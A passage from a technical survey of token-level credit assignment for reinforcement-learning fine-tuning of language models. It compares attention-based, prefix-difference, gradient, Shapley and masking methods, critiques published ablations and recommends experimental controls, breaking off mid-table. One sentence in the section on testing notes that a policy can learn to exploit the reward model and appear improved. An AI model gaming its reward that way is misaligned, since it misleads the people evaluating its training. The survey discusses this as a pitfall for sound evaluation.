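| 8 | 46.0% | 37.6% |
| 4, weights shuffled within each response | 32.6% | 27.0% |

All three limits did better than GRPO, and a limit of 4 did best. Shuffling the weights, which assigns them to the wrong tokens, did worse than uniform weights. Concentrating credit therefore does some harm, which accurate attribution has to outweigh.

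GRAIL's weights don't average exactly 1, because Pala and colleagues limit them without rescaling. If the logarithms of the raw scores follow a bell curve, the lower limit of 0.5 raises the average to 1.04. In a 500-token solution, ten answer tokens with a weight of 5 add another 0.08 to the average. The best version of GRAIL reweights only wrong solutions, which would then get about 12% more total weight than in GRPO. Some of the gain could come from this heavier penalty instead of from better credit assignment within a solution.

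*GEAR* (2026), a method for training agents, rescales its weights with a linear formula that keeps their average close to 1. It also uses the sign of the advantage, so that tokens on which the policy diverges strongly from a teacher model get less weight in good responses and more in bad ones.

Adding a bonus to the advantage, rather than multiplying the advantage, changes the size of the update. Li and colleagues, who developed OAR, object to entropy bonuses for this reason. If two responses have the same advantage, the one with more high-entropy tokens gets more bonuses and produces a larger update. P2T also adds its token rewards, so it has the same property.

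### OAR's threshold

OAR suppresses tokens with low scores and boosts those with high ones. Let $\hat I_t$ be a token's log score after rescaling to between 0 and 1. With a threshold $\tau$ and a boosting coefficient $\beta$, the weight before rescaling is

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} \hat I_t/\tau & \hat I_t < \tau\\[2pt] 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{\hat I_t - \tau}{1-\tau} & \hat I_t \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

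A final step divides all weights by their mean. The main experiments used $\tau = 0.4$ and $\beta = 2$.

Li and colleagues varied the threshold for OAR-G on Qwen2.5-7B. OAR-G only boosts tokens when the threshold is 0 and only suppresses them when it is 1. In the table below, the middle columns show the formula's results for four tokens with rescaled scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and the last two columns show the measured accuracies.

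| Setting | Mean weight before rescaling | Final weights | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90.5% | 75.8% |
| Boost only, $\tau = 0$ | 1.80 | 0.56, 0.78, 1.00, 1.67 | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Balanced, $\tau = 0.3$ | 1.24 | 0, 0.54, 1.04, 2.42 | 91.2% | 78.1% |
| Balanced, $\tau = 0.7$ | 0.96 | 0, 0.30, 0.59, 3.11 | 89.8% | 74.2% |
| Suppress only, $\tau = 1$ | 0.40 | 0, 0.50, 1.00, 2.50 | 85.2% | 70.1% |

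Only the threshold of 0.3 beat GRPO. The boost-only runs were unstable or collapsed, while the suppression-only runs were stable but learned slowly. Li and colleagues conclude that a moderate threshold works best and that making the credit very sparse can hurt performance.

The formula doesn't fully support this explanation. Apart from GRPO itself, boosting alone gives the most even weights, so excessive concentration can't have caused its collapse. The weights for $\tau = 0.3$ and $\tau = 1$ are also almost the same, although the accuracies differ by 6 and 8 points. This similarity doesn't depend on the four example tokens, because with $\beta = 2$ and a threshold of exactly one third, both branches of the formula reduce to $3\hat I_t$, and dividing by the mean then gives the same weights as suppression alone.

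The results would make more sense if these runs had skipped the final rescaling. Boosting alone would then make updates larger, which fits fast learning followed by collapse, and suppressing alone would make them smaller, which fits slow learning. But Li and colleagues describe the rescaling as part of the method. They also write that a threshold of 0.4 boosts the top 60% of tokens, which suggests that the threshold is a percentile rather than a fixed score. A percentile would give different weights from those in the table. Until these details are clear, the ablation is better evidence that the conversion can ruin training than it is for any particular threshold.

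### Defaults for clipping and mixing

For a new experiment, positive weights with mean 1 are the safest starting point. They keep the sign of the response's advantage and don't involve future returns. It helps to standardise the attribution scores within each response before turning them into weights. If the scores are unsigned and a few are enormous, it also helps to take logarithms before standardising, as GRAIL does.

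The weights should stay between 0.25 and 4, the range that worked best in DATC. Raising the softmax temperature until all weights fit this range keeps their mean at 1, while clipping them afterwards does not. Tokens without a reliable score get a weight of 1. The update should treat all weights as constants, particularly when they come from the policy's own gradients. Otherwise the optimiser can improve the objective by changing the weights instead of the policy's choices.

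To mix the weights with uniform credit, use

$$\tilde w_t = (1 - m) + m\, w_t,$$

which also has a mean of 1. A mixing strength of $m = 0.5$ narrows the range to between 0.625 and 2.5. That is a cautious first value, not a tested optimum, and it makes sense to raise it only if the weights beat a shuffled copy of themselves.

For rewards that come step by step, P2T's strength of 0.5 is a reasonable default, after checking that bad steps have negative rewards.

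If the training code requires future returns, the reward of the whole response can be mixed in by adding it at the last token, so that it enters every token's return. *RED* does this, weighting the token rewards by $\beta_c$ and the whole-response reward by $1-\beta_c$. For RED's own rewards, $\beta_c = 1$ usually works well because they don't depend on later tokens. A smaller value is safer for softmax shares. In the Canberra example, the update favours the better response only if $\beta_c$ is below 0.78.

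Zhang and colleagues add the whole score in a similar way when they train on mathematics, but their paper gives two versions of the rule. The main description multiplies the score by the shares. The pseudocode leaves out this multiplication, so the shares add up to 1 whether the response is good or bad. For the Canberra choice, the returns would be 1.17 and 0.81 in the first version and 1.17 and 1.12 in the second. Ending the response gives the higher return in both versions, but the difference is much smaller in the second.

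During training, log the mean weight and its evenness,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{N \sum_t w_t^2},$$

which Li and colleagues use to measure how concentrated OAR's credit is. It equals 1 for uniform weights and 0.64 when half of the tokens have a weight of 1.75 and half 0.25. A mean that drifts away from 1 points to a change in update size, and a sudden fall in evenness means that a few tokens have taken over the update.

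## How attention and Shapley credit compare

Besides gradients and leave-one-token-out occlusion, token scores can come from attention weights, Shapley values, or the prefix differences used in *RED*. Attention weights take almost no extra computation. Shapley values take far more because they average a token's effect over many partly blanked versions of the response.

### Attention weights as shares of the reward

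In an attention layer, each position of the text collects information from the positions it can attend to. At the last position, where the reward model produces its score, one attention head computes

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

where $v_i$ is a vector computed at position $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. Chan and colleagues call their method Attention Based Credit (ABC). It takes these weights from the final layer, averages them over the heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. The reward for token $t$ is $\beta\,\alpha_t\, s(x,y)$, and the last token also gets $(1-\beta)\,s(x,y)$, so the token rewards add up to the score.

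A weight measures how much of $v_i$ enters the mixture, but not what $v_i$ does to the score. Suppose the model had only this one head and computed its score as the inner product of $z$ with a fixed vector $u$. Then

$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(u^\top v_i).$$

ABC leaves out $u^\top v_i$, which determines the sign of a token's contribution. If "Canberra" and "five" each had an attention weight of 0.5, with inner products of 3 and −1, they would contribute +1.5 and −0.5 to a score of 1.0. ABC would give each +0.5.

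All token rewards therefore have the same sign as the response's score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect it to do limited damage because a response with good and bad parts scores closer to 0. However, a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a mixed response may well score far above or below 0. They suggest DeepLIFT, an attribution method with signed scores, as an alternative that takes more compute.

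### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights show which words matter. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that the weights often don't. In the recurrent text models they studied, the weights correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction.

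Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that changing attention weights by hand, one input at a time, ignores the network that produced them. They trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention weights. The original weights were more useful than the alternatives for guiding a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

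The disagreement over attention is about whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits the prediction. That question doesn't matter for token rewards, which depend on the direction and size of each token's effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention doesn't establish either.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the final layer comes after many others. Information from "Canberra" may reach the full stop after it in an earlier layer, and the last position may then get it from the full stop. In the paper's example, a film review ends with "a deeply powerful and moving story." ABC gave much of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to the important words before it.

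### What ABC achieved

Chan and colleagues tested ABC with PPO on three tasks. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to answer requests. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals. This average reflects both how fast a policy learns and how good it becomes.

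| Task | Last token only | Equal split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention clearly helped on film reviews, where splitting the reward equally among the tokens did worse than putting it all on the last one. In dialogue, the equal split achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward across the response. For summaries, the differences are within the uncertainty.

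An automated judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to ordinary PPO's 69.3% of the time. This comparison didn't include the equal split, so it doesn't show how much the attention weights contributed.

Chan and colleagues also lengthened the film reviews in stages, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. Training became less stable as the reviews grew when the reward was on the last token, but it stayed stable with every method that spread the reward, including the equal split. They did little tuning, so other settings might have prevented some of the failures. Using the policy's own attention weights instead of the reward model's worked about as well as ordinary PPO.

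### The Shapley value

Start with every token blanked out and reveal the tokens one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of token $i$ is the change in score when it appears, averaged over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score with only the tokens in $S$ visible, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$.

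For the response with two tokens, A and B, there are only two orders:

| Order | Both tokens needed: A and B get | One token enough: A and B get |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 and 4 | 4 and 0 |
| B first | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 |
| Average | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Occlusion gave 4 and 4 or 0 and 0, because it counts only a token's effect when it comes last. In terms of the contributions $m(T)$ used earlier, the Shapley value is

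$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

Shapley values can be negative, and they add up to the score of the response minus the score of the fully blanked text. They are the only scores that have this property, called completeness, along with three others: tokens with interchangeable effects get equal credit, tokens with no effect get none, and each token's value for the sum of two reward models is the sum of its values for the two models.

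*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the full sentence "I like apples" scores 2.1 and the fully masked sentence scores 0.

| | "I" | "like" | "apples" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with only this word visible | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Score with only this word masked | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
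| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 | 2.1 |

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every subset of tokens, which means 1,024 scores for ten tokens and about $10^{150}$ for 500. Sampling random orders takes less compute, but each order of 500 tokens requires about 500 forward passes, so 100 orders require about 50,000.

Shapley credit also requires the reward model to score text with many missing tokens. Occlusion blanks out one token at a time, but Shapley sampling adds tokens in a random order, from an empty response to the full one, so on average half of them are missing. If the reward model scores such text erratically, the Shapley values will average those erratic scores.

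### The link to integrated gradients

Suppose each token $i$ is visible with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The expected score is

$$f(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \sum_S v(S) \prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1-p_j).$$

This function is called the multilinear extension because it is linear in each $p_i$ separately. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that averaging its gradient along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal, gives the Shapley values.

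To prove this, note that the slope of a linear function equals its change from 0 to 1. The slope in $p_i$ is therefore the expected change in score when token $i$ goes from hidden to visible:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i} = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\; \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{\substack{j \notin S\\ j \ne i}} (1-p_j)\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

On the diagonal, every probability equals $\alpha$, so a set of $k$ tokens has the weight $\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}$. Averaging this weight over $\alpha$ gives

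$$\int_0^1 \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}\, d\alpha = \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!},$$

which is exactly the weight in the Shapley formula. Therefore

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients have the same form, with a different function in place of $f$. Let $h(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ be the network's score when the embedding of each token $i$ is $e'_i + p_i(e_i - e'_i)$. The integrated gradients score for token $i$ is the average of $\partial h/\partial p_i$ along the diagonal $p_1 = \dots = p_n$ from 0 to 1.

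If the Shapley calculation uses the same attribution baseline for hidden tokens, $f$ and $h$ agree whenever every token is fully present or fully absent. When any token is only partly present, $f$ averages the scores of texts with whole tokens missing, while $h$ is the network's score for blended embeddings.

Suppose a response earns 4 points only if tokens A and B are both present, and the network's score between the endpoints is $h = 4a^2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of A and B. The multilinear extension is $f = 4ab$.

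| | Slope for A on the diagonal | Slope for B on the diagonal | Average slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, $f = 4ab$ | $4\alpha$ | $4\alpha$ | 2 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients, $h = 4a^2b$ | $8\alpha^2$ | $4\alpha^2$ | 2.67 and 1.33 |

Both methods distribute 4 points, but integrated gradients gives A twice as much as B, even though neither token raises the score without the other. The methods are certain to agree only if the network's interpolation matches the multilinear extension. Otherwise, they can still agree by symmetry. In the earlier saturated example, $h = 4\cdot\min(1,a+b)$ and $f = 4(a+b-ab)$ differ between the endpoints, but both give each token 2 points. Integrated gradients is therefore not a reliable shortcut to Shapley values for a real reward model.

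### SCAR: credit for spans

SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) makes Shapley values practical to compute by crediting larger units in longer responses. It uses single tokens for very short responses, phrases found by a grammatical parser for medium ones, and sentences for long ones. To score a combination of units, SCAR leaves their words in place and fills the other positions with empty spaces. It gives each unit's whole Shapley value to the unit's last token, and can mix these values with the original reward, which falls on the last token of the response.

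The Shapley calculation sets the score of the fully blanked response to 0 instead of measuring it. The Shapley values then add up to the score of the response, so the total doesn't depend on how the reward model rates a long row of blanks. But each unit's credit does depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. With five units, adding 10 to every measured score adds 2 to each unit's credit.

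Cao and colleagues also use the Owen value to reduce the number of combinations. They arrange the units in groups. To credit a unit, they consider combinations within its own group, but include or exclude every other group as a whole. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially.

Owen values don't equal Shapley values in general, although Koo and colleagues write that they provably do. Suppose tokens A, B and C together score 6, but the score is 0 if any of them is missing. Each token's Shapley value is 2. If A and B form one group and C another, each group gets 3, so the Owen values are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The credit therefore depends partly on how the parser groups the text.

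In the film review example, SCAR gave "moving" +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while several words in "disturbing to sit through" got negative values. Cao and colleagues then trained models with PPO on the same three kinds of task as Chan and colleagues, but used a 1-billion-parameter model for summaries. The table shows the reward on test prompts after training, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | Last token only | Equal split | ABC | SCAR |
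|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

SCAR had the highest reward on all three tasks. Language models acting as judges also preferred its summaries to ABC's in 60.3% of comparisons, and its dialogue responses in 54.9%. Against ordinary PPO, the figures were 61.2% and 56.3%. The uncertainty is harder to assess because SCAR's reported spread over the five seeds for film reviews is 0.00, compared with 1.60 for ABC, and that is surprisingly small for reinforcement learning.

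On summaries of about 50 tokens, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with token-level SCAR and 7 with phrase-level SCAR. The two reached similar rewards, although Cao and colleagues ran each only once. Per GPU hour, token-level SCAR did worse than ABC and phrase-level SCAR did better than all the alternatives, so token-level credit wasn't worth the extra computation on this task.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) presents SCAR as a solution to another problem, which is that earlier methods scored unfinished responses, while reward models learn from complete ones. But a response with blanks in the middle is also unlike the complete responses. Filling the gaps with text sampled from the policy would be more realistic, and Cao and colleagues describe this as ideal, but it would require generating new text for every combination.

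### Koo and colleagues: tuning the mix

Koo and colleagues estimate token scores with SHAP, a software package for Shapley-style attributions, and with LIME. LIME fits a linear model to the scores of randomly masked texts and uses each token's coefficient as its attribution. The same kind of fit gives Shapley values if the masked texts have suitable weights.

A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares of the reward. This discards one of the main advantages over attention, because when the reward is positive, a harmful token gets a small share of it instead of a negative reward. The final per-token rewards are a weighted average of these shares and the original reward on the last token.

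Koo and colleagues choose the weights by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next weights to try. They ran 25 trials, each training with PPO on 80 prompts, and compared the average rewards on held-out prompts. They then ran the full training with the best weights.

The experiments used dialogue prompts from HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter model and from UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter model. The win rates are length-corrected and measure how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

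| Token rewards | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% |
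| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

SHAP with a fixed weight beat the ordinary reward by 5 points in win rate on HH-RLHF and lost to it by 4 on UltraFeedback. The tuned mix of SHAP and LIME had the best rewards on both datasets. Adding attention to this mix made all four results worse, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this to too few trials.

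The search is also biased toward weights it tries later. When a trial sets a new record, the next trials continue from its trained policy instead of starting over, so later weights may look better only because they start from a better policy. Running the winning weights and a few random ones from the same starting point would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the starting policy.

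### Prefix differences

*RED* rewards each token with the change in score from one prefix to the next. It needs no attribution baseline because it never replaces any part of the input. A reward model that reads from left to right computes an internal state at every position, so applying its scoring layer to every state gives all the prefix scores in one forward pass. The differences can be negative, and they add up to the full score minus the score of the prompt alone, a harmless offset.

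In Shapley terms, RED adds tokens in only one order, left to right, and cuts off the remaining tokens instead of blanking them out. If both tokens are needed, the second gets all 4 points, and if either is enough, the first gets them. A second mention of "Canberra" would therefore get little credit, while the first would keep its own.

Unreliable scores for unfinished text can still distort individual rewards. Suppose the score is 0.9 after "The capital is Canberra.", falls to −0.3 after "About five million people live", and rises to 0.5 when "there." completes the sentence. The last two tokens then share a reward of +0.8, even though the statement they complete is false.

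Chan et al., Cao et al. and Koo et al. all defend their methods with potential-based reward shaping. Under this theory, adding the change in some quantity to each reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the quantity depends only on the text so far. RED's prefix scores meet this condition. In the other three methods, the quantity depends on the finished response, which can bias updates, as it does in Grad2Reward.

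RED's own proof also limits what the method can do. Write $\Phi$ for the prefix score and $V$ for the expected remaining reward under the original scheme. With RED, the expected remaining reward becomes $V - \Phi$. If adding a token moves the text from state $s$ to state $s'$, its advantage, ignoring any reward that both schemes share, is

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] = V(s') - V(s),$$

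the same as before. With a perfect critic, RED would therefore change nothing. It can help because real critics are imperfect, and this one only has to learn a correction to the prefix score instead of predicting the final score from scratch.

Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on Nectar, a set of question-answering prompts. The last two columns below give the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged better than the starting model's, minus the percentage it judged worse.

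| Starting model | Reward: PPO | Reward: PPO with ABC | Reward: PPO with RED | GPT-4 margin: PPO | GPT-4 margin: PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

RED raised the reward for all three models, but only the oldest clearly improved in GPT-4's evaluations. The other two had more wins with RED, but also more losses. On summaries, RED raised the reward from 0.62 to 1.67 for Qwen2.5, but only from 0.218 to 0.222 for LLaMA.

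In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the rewards' spread within a response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat PPO that received the reward only on the last token. Precise token rewards seem to matter less here than having some reward before the last token.

These experiments also weaken the case for attention. Adding ABC to the same algorithm lowered the reward in all six of Li and colleagues' comparisons and in Cao and colleagues' dialogue task. It raised the reward in Cao and colleagues' other two tasks and on both of Koo and colleagues' prompt sets. The studies used different models and settings, so it isn't clear why their results disagree, but ABC's advantage evidently isn't robust.

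### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods for a 500-token response. The compute figures include scoring the response itself and count a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | What a token's score measures | Signed? | What the scores add up to | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (ABC) | How strongly the last position attends to it | No | The score, by construction | 1 |
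| Prefix differences (RED) | Change in the running score when it is added | Yes | Score minus prompt-only score | 1 |
| Saliency norm | How sensitive the score is at its position | No | Nothing in particular | 3 |
| Gradient times embedding | Estimated effect of replacing it | Yes | Score difference only if the model is nearly linear | 3 |
| Directional credit (DATC) | Estimated gain from reinforcing it | Yes | Nothing in particular | 3, plus a comparison with the vocabulary |
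| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Average slope on the path from the baseline | Yes | Score minus baseline score | 150 |
| Occlusion | Exact effect of replacing it alone | Yes | Score difference only if tokens act independently | 501 |
| LIME, 1,000 masked texts | Coefficient in a linear fit | Yes | Not guaranteed | About 1,000 |
| Shapley, 100 random orders | Average effect over the sampled orders | Yes | Score minus blank score | About 50,000 |
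| Owen values for 20 sentences (SCAR) | Average effect of a whole sentence | Yes | The score, if the blank score is set to 0 | A few hundred |

RED is the natural first choice for PPO with a left-to-right reward model because it takes almost no extra computation and doesn't bias the updates. Plotting the prefix scores of a few dozen responses before training is worthwhile, because if they jump at every full stop, scoring only at sentence ends should reduce the noise. The case for RED is weaker with GRPO, which has no critic for RED to help and outperformed RED in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

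Gradient times embedding or DATC is more suitable for GRPO when responses are long and the reward model's weights are available. Both give every token a signed score, and the compute they require hardly depends on response length. DATC suits the update better if the policy and reward model share a tokenizer.

Occlusion makes sense for short responses, for reward models that return only a number, and for checking gradient estimates on a sample of tokens. Shapley credit for sentences or phrases works better than occlusion when a response repeats itself or its parts depend on one another. Scoring twenty sentences this way takes about as much computation as occluding 500 tokens, but every token in a sentence gets the same score.

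Integrated gradients is mainly useful for examining individual responses where a single gradient seems saturated. A saliency norm is useful only for finding positions to examine more closely.

Attention weights are a reasonable comparison that takes little extra work when the training code already handles token rewards. They are a poor choice for responses that mix correct and incorrect statements, because they can't reward one and penalise the other. Tuning a combination of several methods, as Koo and colleagues do, is worth considering only if there is enough compute to repeat the search from a fixed starting policy.

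## Testing whether the token rewards improve training

A policy can improve under token rewards even when those rewards go to the wrong tokens. The rewards may make the updates larger or add information from an extra reward model, or the run may be lucky. An experiment has to rule out these explanations to show that attribution itself helps.

### Controls

The basic test compares training on the token rewards with training on uniform credit, using the same starting policy, prompts, number of responses and optimizer. Three more runs change only how the weights are distributed across the tokens.

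| Run | How to set it up | What it means if the real weights do better |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | Compute the real weights, then permute them within each response | It matters which token gets which weight |
| Random weights | Draw weights with the same mean and spread as the real ones | Uneven weights alone don't explain the gain |
| Inverted weights | Give the largest weight to the lowest-scoring token, and so on | High scores mark tokens that deserve larger updates |

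Shuffling is the most informative of these controls because each response keeps the same set of weights, whereas random weights often have a different spread from the real ones. Li and colleagues, for instance, drew the weights for OAR's random control uniformly between 0 and 1. If a method scores whole spans, its control should shuffle whole spans too, since weights that vary from token to token partly average out.

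*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of a comparison can depend on whether the methods get equal numbers of updates or equal training time. It tests a process reward that doesn't use attribution. The method cuts each solution at five points, lets the policy finish the solution several times from each cut, and credits each segment with the change in the share of correct answers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward led GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates but trailed it by 7.8 points after equal training time, because generating the extra endings took so long. Attribution generates no extra text, but it still takes time. DATC adds 5.7% to 9.1% to total GPU time, and the span masking in *Beyond Uniform Credit* adds 32% to 74% to training time.

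The GRPO run also needs a well-chosen learning rate. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, doubling it raised GRPO's accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B by 1.9 points, as much as their best method gained there. The same change lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B by about 3 points. A gain over GRPO at a single learning rate may therefore only show that GRPO's learning rate was too low.

Small gains take many seeds to detect. The best method in that study, which trains on prompts of medium difficulty, gained 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B when averaged over 60 seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.1. This implies that the gain had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across pairs of runs. With three seeds, the same variation would give an interval of about ±3.4 points.

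Finally, the evaluation should use something other than the reward model that supplied the token rewards, such as reference answers, a different judge or human readers. Otherwise a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model will appear to have improved.

### Masked spans on grade-school mathematics

*Beyond Uniform Credit* compared uniform, random and inverted weights, with three seeds for each. Its method uses pattern matching to find up to ten spans in a solution, mostly calculations and sentences. It replaces each span with padding and measures how far the log-probability of the written answer falls. It then gives the spans weights from 0.5 to 4, with the highest weights for the largest falls. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

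| Model | Masking weights | Uniform | Random | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 81.9 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.5 |

The masking weights came first and the inverted weights last on all three models. The gain over uniform credit is about one point and is statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.002). With three seeds, a p-value that low means the gain varied by only about one test problem between seeds. This consistency may be partly luck, because each method's own accuracy varied by more than that.

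The comparison with uniform credit isn't quite fair, because the weights don't average 1. Tokens with weights above 3.3 make up 26.3% of all tokens and receive 42.5% of the total weight, so the average weight must be between 2.0 and 2.5. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor, but not differences in average weight between responses. The random run is easy to beat because its weights vary by token, while the real ones vary by span. The inverted run is a better control because it uses the same spans and range of weights. The real weights beat it by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

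A high score still doesn't mean that a span is correct. Spans in wrong solutions had slightly larger effects on average than spans in correct ones. "Distractors", spans whose removal makes the written answer more likely, were more common in correct solutions (4.9% of spans) than in wrong ones (3.2%). *Beyond Uniform Credit* links distractors to failure because 76.1% of them occurred in wrong solutions, but 82.9% of all the spans came from wrong solutions. In a wrong solution, a distractor may even be the part that was right, since it makes the wrong answer less likely.

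The method didn't help with programming. On MBPP+, a set of coding problems, it was ahead by 1.1 points at step 25, but behind by 2.9 at step 250 and by 0.3 at step 300. The pattern matching detects arithmetic but misses loops and conditions. *Beyond Uniform Credit* also suggests that a program's correctness depends on many parts at once, so masking one span reveals less than it does in a calculation with a single numerical answer.

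*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) gives sensitive tokens less credit and still beats GRPO on mathematics, so the result for inverted weights doesn't establish a general rule that sensitive tokens deserve more credit. The paper measures sensitivity by how much a token's probability changes when the prompt praises or condemns the whole solution in advance. The probability changes most for words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and hardly at all for numbers and operators. Masking instead identifies the text the answer depends on, so the two scores pick out almost opposite kinds of token.

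### P2T on mathematics

Wu and colleagues compared P2T with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, using eight attempts per problem. These benchmarks have reference answers, so the evaluation doesn't depend on the process reward model.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with P2T | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.0% | 53.8% | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.4% | 35.8% | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4% | 57.2% | 6.8 |
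| Qwen3-1.7B, with long reasoning | 66.7% | 69.2% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, without long reasoning | 47.8% | 53.0% | 5.2 |

P2T beat GRPO on every benchmark in every row, and on all five benchmarks for a model that reads images. But in all these comparisons, P2T used a process reward model while GRPO used only the final answers. Wu and colleagues separated the effect of attribution from that of the process reward model only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Equal step rewards reached 50.6% on that model, so attribution can account for at most 3.2 points of P2T's 5.8-point lead over GRPO.

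Wu and colleagues report no shuffled control even for the 3.2-point gain. They also report no run that divides the same bonus equally among the tokens in each step, which would show how much of the gain comes simply from larger rewards. Nor do they report how much the results vary across seeds.

It is also unclear which rule produced the results. In the conference version, Wu and colleagues divide the bonus among tokens with a softmax over signed scores and multiply the token rewards by 0.1 for models such as Qwen2.5. In the October 2026 revision, they divide it in proportion to the scores' absolute values and use a multiplier of 1 for all models. The benchmark scores are the same in both versions, including 40.3% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Such different rules are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so it makes sense to try both when repeating the experiment.

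On a mixture of mathematics and programming problems, P2T averaged 40.7%, compared with 38.4% for SPRO, 36.0% for PRIME and 33.5% for GRPO. SPRO and PRIME also use token rewards, which they compute from ratios of probabilities between two models. Unlike P2T, neither has a ready-made process reward model, so P2T's advantage over them may again come partly or wholly from the information in that model rather than from the method.

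### Grad2Reward on rubric-scored tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on two medical and two scientific question sets. The judge that supplied the gradients was a frozen copy of the untrained policy. Two larger models, one Qwen and one Mistral, graded the final answers separately.

| Model | HealthBench, Qwen grader: GRPO | Grad2Reward | HealthBench, Mistral grader: GRPO | Grad2Reward |
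|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 36.4 |
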